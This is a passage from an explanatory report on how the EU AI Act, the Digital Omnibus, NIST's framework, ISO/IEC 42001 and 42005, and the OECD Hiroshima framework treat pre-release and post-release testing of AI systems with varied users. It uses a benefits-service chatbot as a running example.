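Even honest, well-informed practitioners can't observe harms that didn't happen. Hadley and colleagues found that almost everyone struggled to define success for a review board. One board counted approvals and the problems it caught before deployment, another counted overdue findings, and a third treated the lack of public failures as a sign of success. A lack of public failures may mean that the board works well, or that customers don't know whom to blame. Staff can also look unproductive when their success means that nothing goes wrong, and one interviewee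 said that such staff were often among the first to lose their jobs.

An organisation with many products could learn more by introducing a release gate in stages. It could randomly choose half its product teams to start this year, with the rest starting next year, and give all of them the same tests. It could compare how many serious findings each half fixed before release, and how many customers in a random sample of cases came to harm afterwards. Only the second comparison would show whether the gate protected anybody, and it would need far more customers than the first if the harm is rare.

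## What laws, standards and reporting schemes ask for

Google, Salesforce and TELUS chose to test with varied employees, which none of the main international texts on managing AI risk would have required. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, but none concerns who does the testing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) comes closer to addressing this, but it only makes recommendations. Organisations can voluntarily disclose what they do through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers the assessment of its effects on people.

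| Text | Force at the end of 2026 | Closest it comes to testing with varied users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Duty, from December 2027 at the earliest | Testing before release, and consideration of children and vulnerable groups |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Conditions on an optional test, since August 2026 | A plan that describes the people in the test, and their consent |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Duty, with little effect before December 2027 | Collecting and reviewing experience from use |
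| NIST framework | Recommendation | Diverse teams, separate assessors and representative participants |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirement for organisations that want a certificate | An impact assessment, by a method the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Recommendation | Advice on carrying out that assessment |
| Hiroshima framework | Voluntary disclosure | A description of how the organisation evaluates risk |

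### Testing before release under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and public authorities' assessments of who qualifies for benefits. The benefits service's chatbot would be high-risk if the service were in the EU and the chatbot assessed claims. It probably would not be if it only explained published rules, but the classification is less clear when a customer describes her household and asks whether she qualifies.

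The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text on risk management, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, evaluate them, and take measures against them throughout the system's life. Providers must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. But Article 9 does not specify who the testers should be, so a provider can consider vulnerable groups without having any of their members test the system.

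A small internal test would meet only part of this duty. Testing has to help the provider choose its safety measures, which the mail-room tester's session did. It also has to show that the system performs consistently, which takes more people. Suppose the service decides that no more than 5% of users may leave wrongly believing they have reported a change. A test with ten employees can help the service decide what to measure, but it is too small to show that the service has met this threshold. Even if nobody makes the mistake, the service needs 59 independent sessions to support the claim at 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

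A recorded finding still has legal weight. Before the mail-room session, the service might have argued that nobody could foresee the harm in a polite "thank you", but once the participant's remark is in the log, the risk is known. Article 9 requires the provider to remove or reduce such a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and to use other controls for what remains. The designer's second fix, which changed the chatbot's replies, follows this order better than her first, which added a line to the start page. The duty also covers foreseeable risks that the provider never looked for, so skipping tests to avoid a record would not remove it.

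Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

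Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That date appears in the regulation's paragraph on existing systems, so a new benefits system released in 2028 would probably have to comply at once. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, instead lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general.

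### Consent and personal data in user tests

Most internal tests fall outside the AI Act. Article 2(8), reproduced in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the mail-room tester sits in a meeting room and asks about an invented brother, the Act does not govern how her employer runs the session. If she tries a high-risk system on her own benefit claim, the stricter rules for real-world tests may apply.

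Those rules are in Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 60 permits but does not require providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. This permission first covered only the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. A provider must first send the national authority a plan. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan describes the test's aims, methods, duration and population. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains that the provider may treat thirty days of silence from the authority as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must also register the test.

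Article 61 requires that participants receive clear information about the test and give their consent freely. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61* adds that they may refuse or withdraw without giving a reason and without suffering for it, a right that matters particularly to employees. According to the law firm activeMind.legal, the provider must also tell participants how to ask it to reverse or disregard the system's output, for example if the system wrongly rejects their claim during a trial. The European Commission's *Recital 141* allows law enforcement to test without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible.

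A provider would show that it had followed these rules by producing the plan, the registration and dated consent forms. These documents could not show that it had recruited the right people. An official who read the plan might ask why a trial of a benefits system included nobody with limited English, but approval does not depend on having a varied group of participants. The Act also requires extra safeguards for vulnerable participants, which may tempt a provider to avoid recruiting them. Excluding them would protect them from risks during the trial, but would leave them exposed after release to problems that the trial missed.

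The Digital Omnibus also eased the privacy rules that make it hard to compare groups. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers of any AI system, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A service could plausibly rely on this to check whether its chatbot misleads blind customers more often than others. But the article doesn't require this check, and a service that could do it with anonymous data would have to use that instead.

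### Monitoring after release under the AI Act

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. *Post-market monitoring*, a guide from the vendor Standard Intelligence, describes this as actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing data from deployers and other sources throughout the system's life. *Chapter IX*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the purpose as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that collected complaints but never reviewed them would therefore not meet the Act's requirements. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider any new risks that the monitoring reveals.

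The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It has little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems released before then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities are not exempt, but have until 2030 to comply.

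As evidence, a provider will need a written monitoring plan and records of what it collected and did. The EU originally intended to impose a standard template for the plan, but the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to suit the plan to their organisation, but it could weaken the monitoring of customers who seldom complain. A plan that counted only complaints might look thorough and still miss the Vietnamese speakers whom the benefits chatbot had misled. The Commission could reduce this risk by using the template to ask providers which users their data leaves out.

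### What NIST recommends

NIST's framework is voluntary, but its advice on testing with people is more specific than the AI Act's. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered items. Four of these bear directly on user testing:

- **Govern 3.1:** A diverse team should inform decisions about AI risk throughout the lifecycle. The differences may be in demographics, discipline, experience, expertise or background.
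- **Measure 1.3:** Regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The organisation should also consult users and affected communities as necessary, given how much risk it accepts.
- **Measure 2.2:** Evaluations with human subjects should protect the participants and represent the relevant population.
- **Measure 3.3:** Users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation should use this feedback in its evaluations.

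Govern 3.1 covers the people who inform decisions, so a company could follow it with a varied review board even if its ten testers all think alike. Measure 1.3 comes closest to supporting the use of internal testers, since colleagues from other departments meet its condition of not having built the system. But it specifies experts, and the mail-room tester's useful knowledge came from having claimed food assistance herself. She fits better among the users it recommends consulting, and the organisation's own risk tolerance determines how much of that consultation is enough.

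Measure 2.2 can conflict with the reason for choosing a diverse group, which is to discover problems that affect few people. A team needs a deliberately unbalanced sample for that, such as one with extra screen-reader users, but it needs a representative sample to estimate how often customers have a problem. The team should record which kind it used, so that nobody later reports "two of our ten testers" as 20% of customers.

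Nobody has to prove that they follow a voluntary framework, though a customer can make it binding by contract. Good evidence of following one would show who the testers were, why they were chosen, how they were related to the team that built the system, and how they compared with its real users. It would also include a log linking each finding to a decision. NIST's ARIA pilot, which used public red teamers and separate annotators, is an example of assessment by people who did not build the system.

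The item on diverse teams may be removed. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), slides from March, still listed this revision among the agency's tasks, and in August its website described the revision as in progress. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The next day, NIST's *Super intelligence* page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The 2023 items therefore remain NIST's published advice.

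The order is most likely to affect the explicit mentions of diversity, in Govern 3.1 and in an item on who should describe a system's context. NIST could delete these and keep the advice on separate assessors, representative participants and user feedback. An organisation that followed that advice would still have good reason to recruit people like its customers. But an employee who wanted more varied testing could no longer cite a government framework that recommends a diverse team.

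### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. To be certified, an organisation has an outside body audit that system. The auditors examine records and interview staff to check whether the organisation assesses risks, corrects failures and reviews its own performance, but they do not certify that a particular chatbot is safe or fair.

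The standard requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to keep the results. Its annex lists controls that include testing a system, letting staff raise concerns, and giving outsiders a way to report harm. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the decision. Certification does not require a diverse group of testers, so a company could pass with automated tests and an impact assessment that specialists wrote without consulting users.

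Certification can still strengthen a rule that an organisation has set for itself, because someone outside the product team checks whether it is followed. Suppose the benefits service's procedure says that ten colleagues, including at least two who use assistive technology, must try every major update. An auditor who finds from the records that only half of the updates were tested this way can report the failure and require a correction. The possibility of such a report also gives a cautious manager a reason to keep the procedure vague.

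ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, and how to document the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. Organisations can't be certified against it because it contains recommendations rather than requirements. User testing can supply some of the information for an assessment. The mail-room session, for example, would supply both a foreseeable misunderstanding and its likely harm to a customer. The service would have to separately interview people who never use the chatbot, such as the elderly woman whose son asks on her behalf.

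An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that a system complies with the AI Act. The EU presumes compliance only where a provider follows standards published for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal. Delays in preparing those standards were one reason the EU postponed Article 9.

### What companies disclose under the Hiroshima framework

In 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework based on the code in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about their practices, including how they identify risks, handle incidents and share information. They can satisfy the framework by describing their testing, even if the testers were few or similar to one another.

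The OECD gives different figures for the first round of reporting. *Shaping trustworthy AI* covers 19 organisations that reported between February and April 2025, *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses submissions from 20, and the framework's page lists 25 reports. All the organisations volunteered, so they probably had more to report than the companies that did not take part.

*Shaping trustworthy AI* found that organisations evaluated risk using methods including technical tests, attempts to break their systems, expert review and consultation with stakeholders. Larger companies often concentrated on broad risks such as bias, and smaller ones on risks in their own sector. A growing number of organisations were using AI to test other AI. Companies that sell to the public often published their findings, while those that sell to businesses tended to share them privately with clients.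 A supplier might therefore tell a bank about a chatbot's weaknesses without the bank's customers finding out.

The summary gives no count of the organisations that tested with users or with their own staff, so it can't show how common either practice is. The Salesforce and TELUS submissions also give no figures for what the companies' employees found.

Participants told the OECD that reporting had helped them coordinate work and clarify responsibilities within their organisations. Reporting could be useful even if no outsider reads the reports, since a manager who has to describe the company's user testing may discover that it does none. Participants also asked for annual updates, clearer guidance and more structured answers, such as drop-down menus. Menus would make companies easier to compare, but an option such as "diverse internal testing" would not show how many people a company had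 consulted.

Version 2.0 extended the framework beyond developers to organisations that deploy or provide advanced AI systems. This matters for user testing because a deployer is usually closer to the people at risk. A language model's developer may know how often it gives false answers, but only the benefits service can report that a customer thought the chatbot had updated her case.
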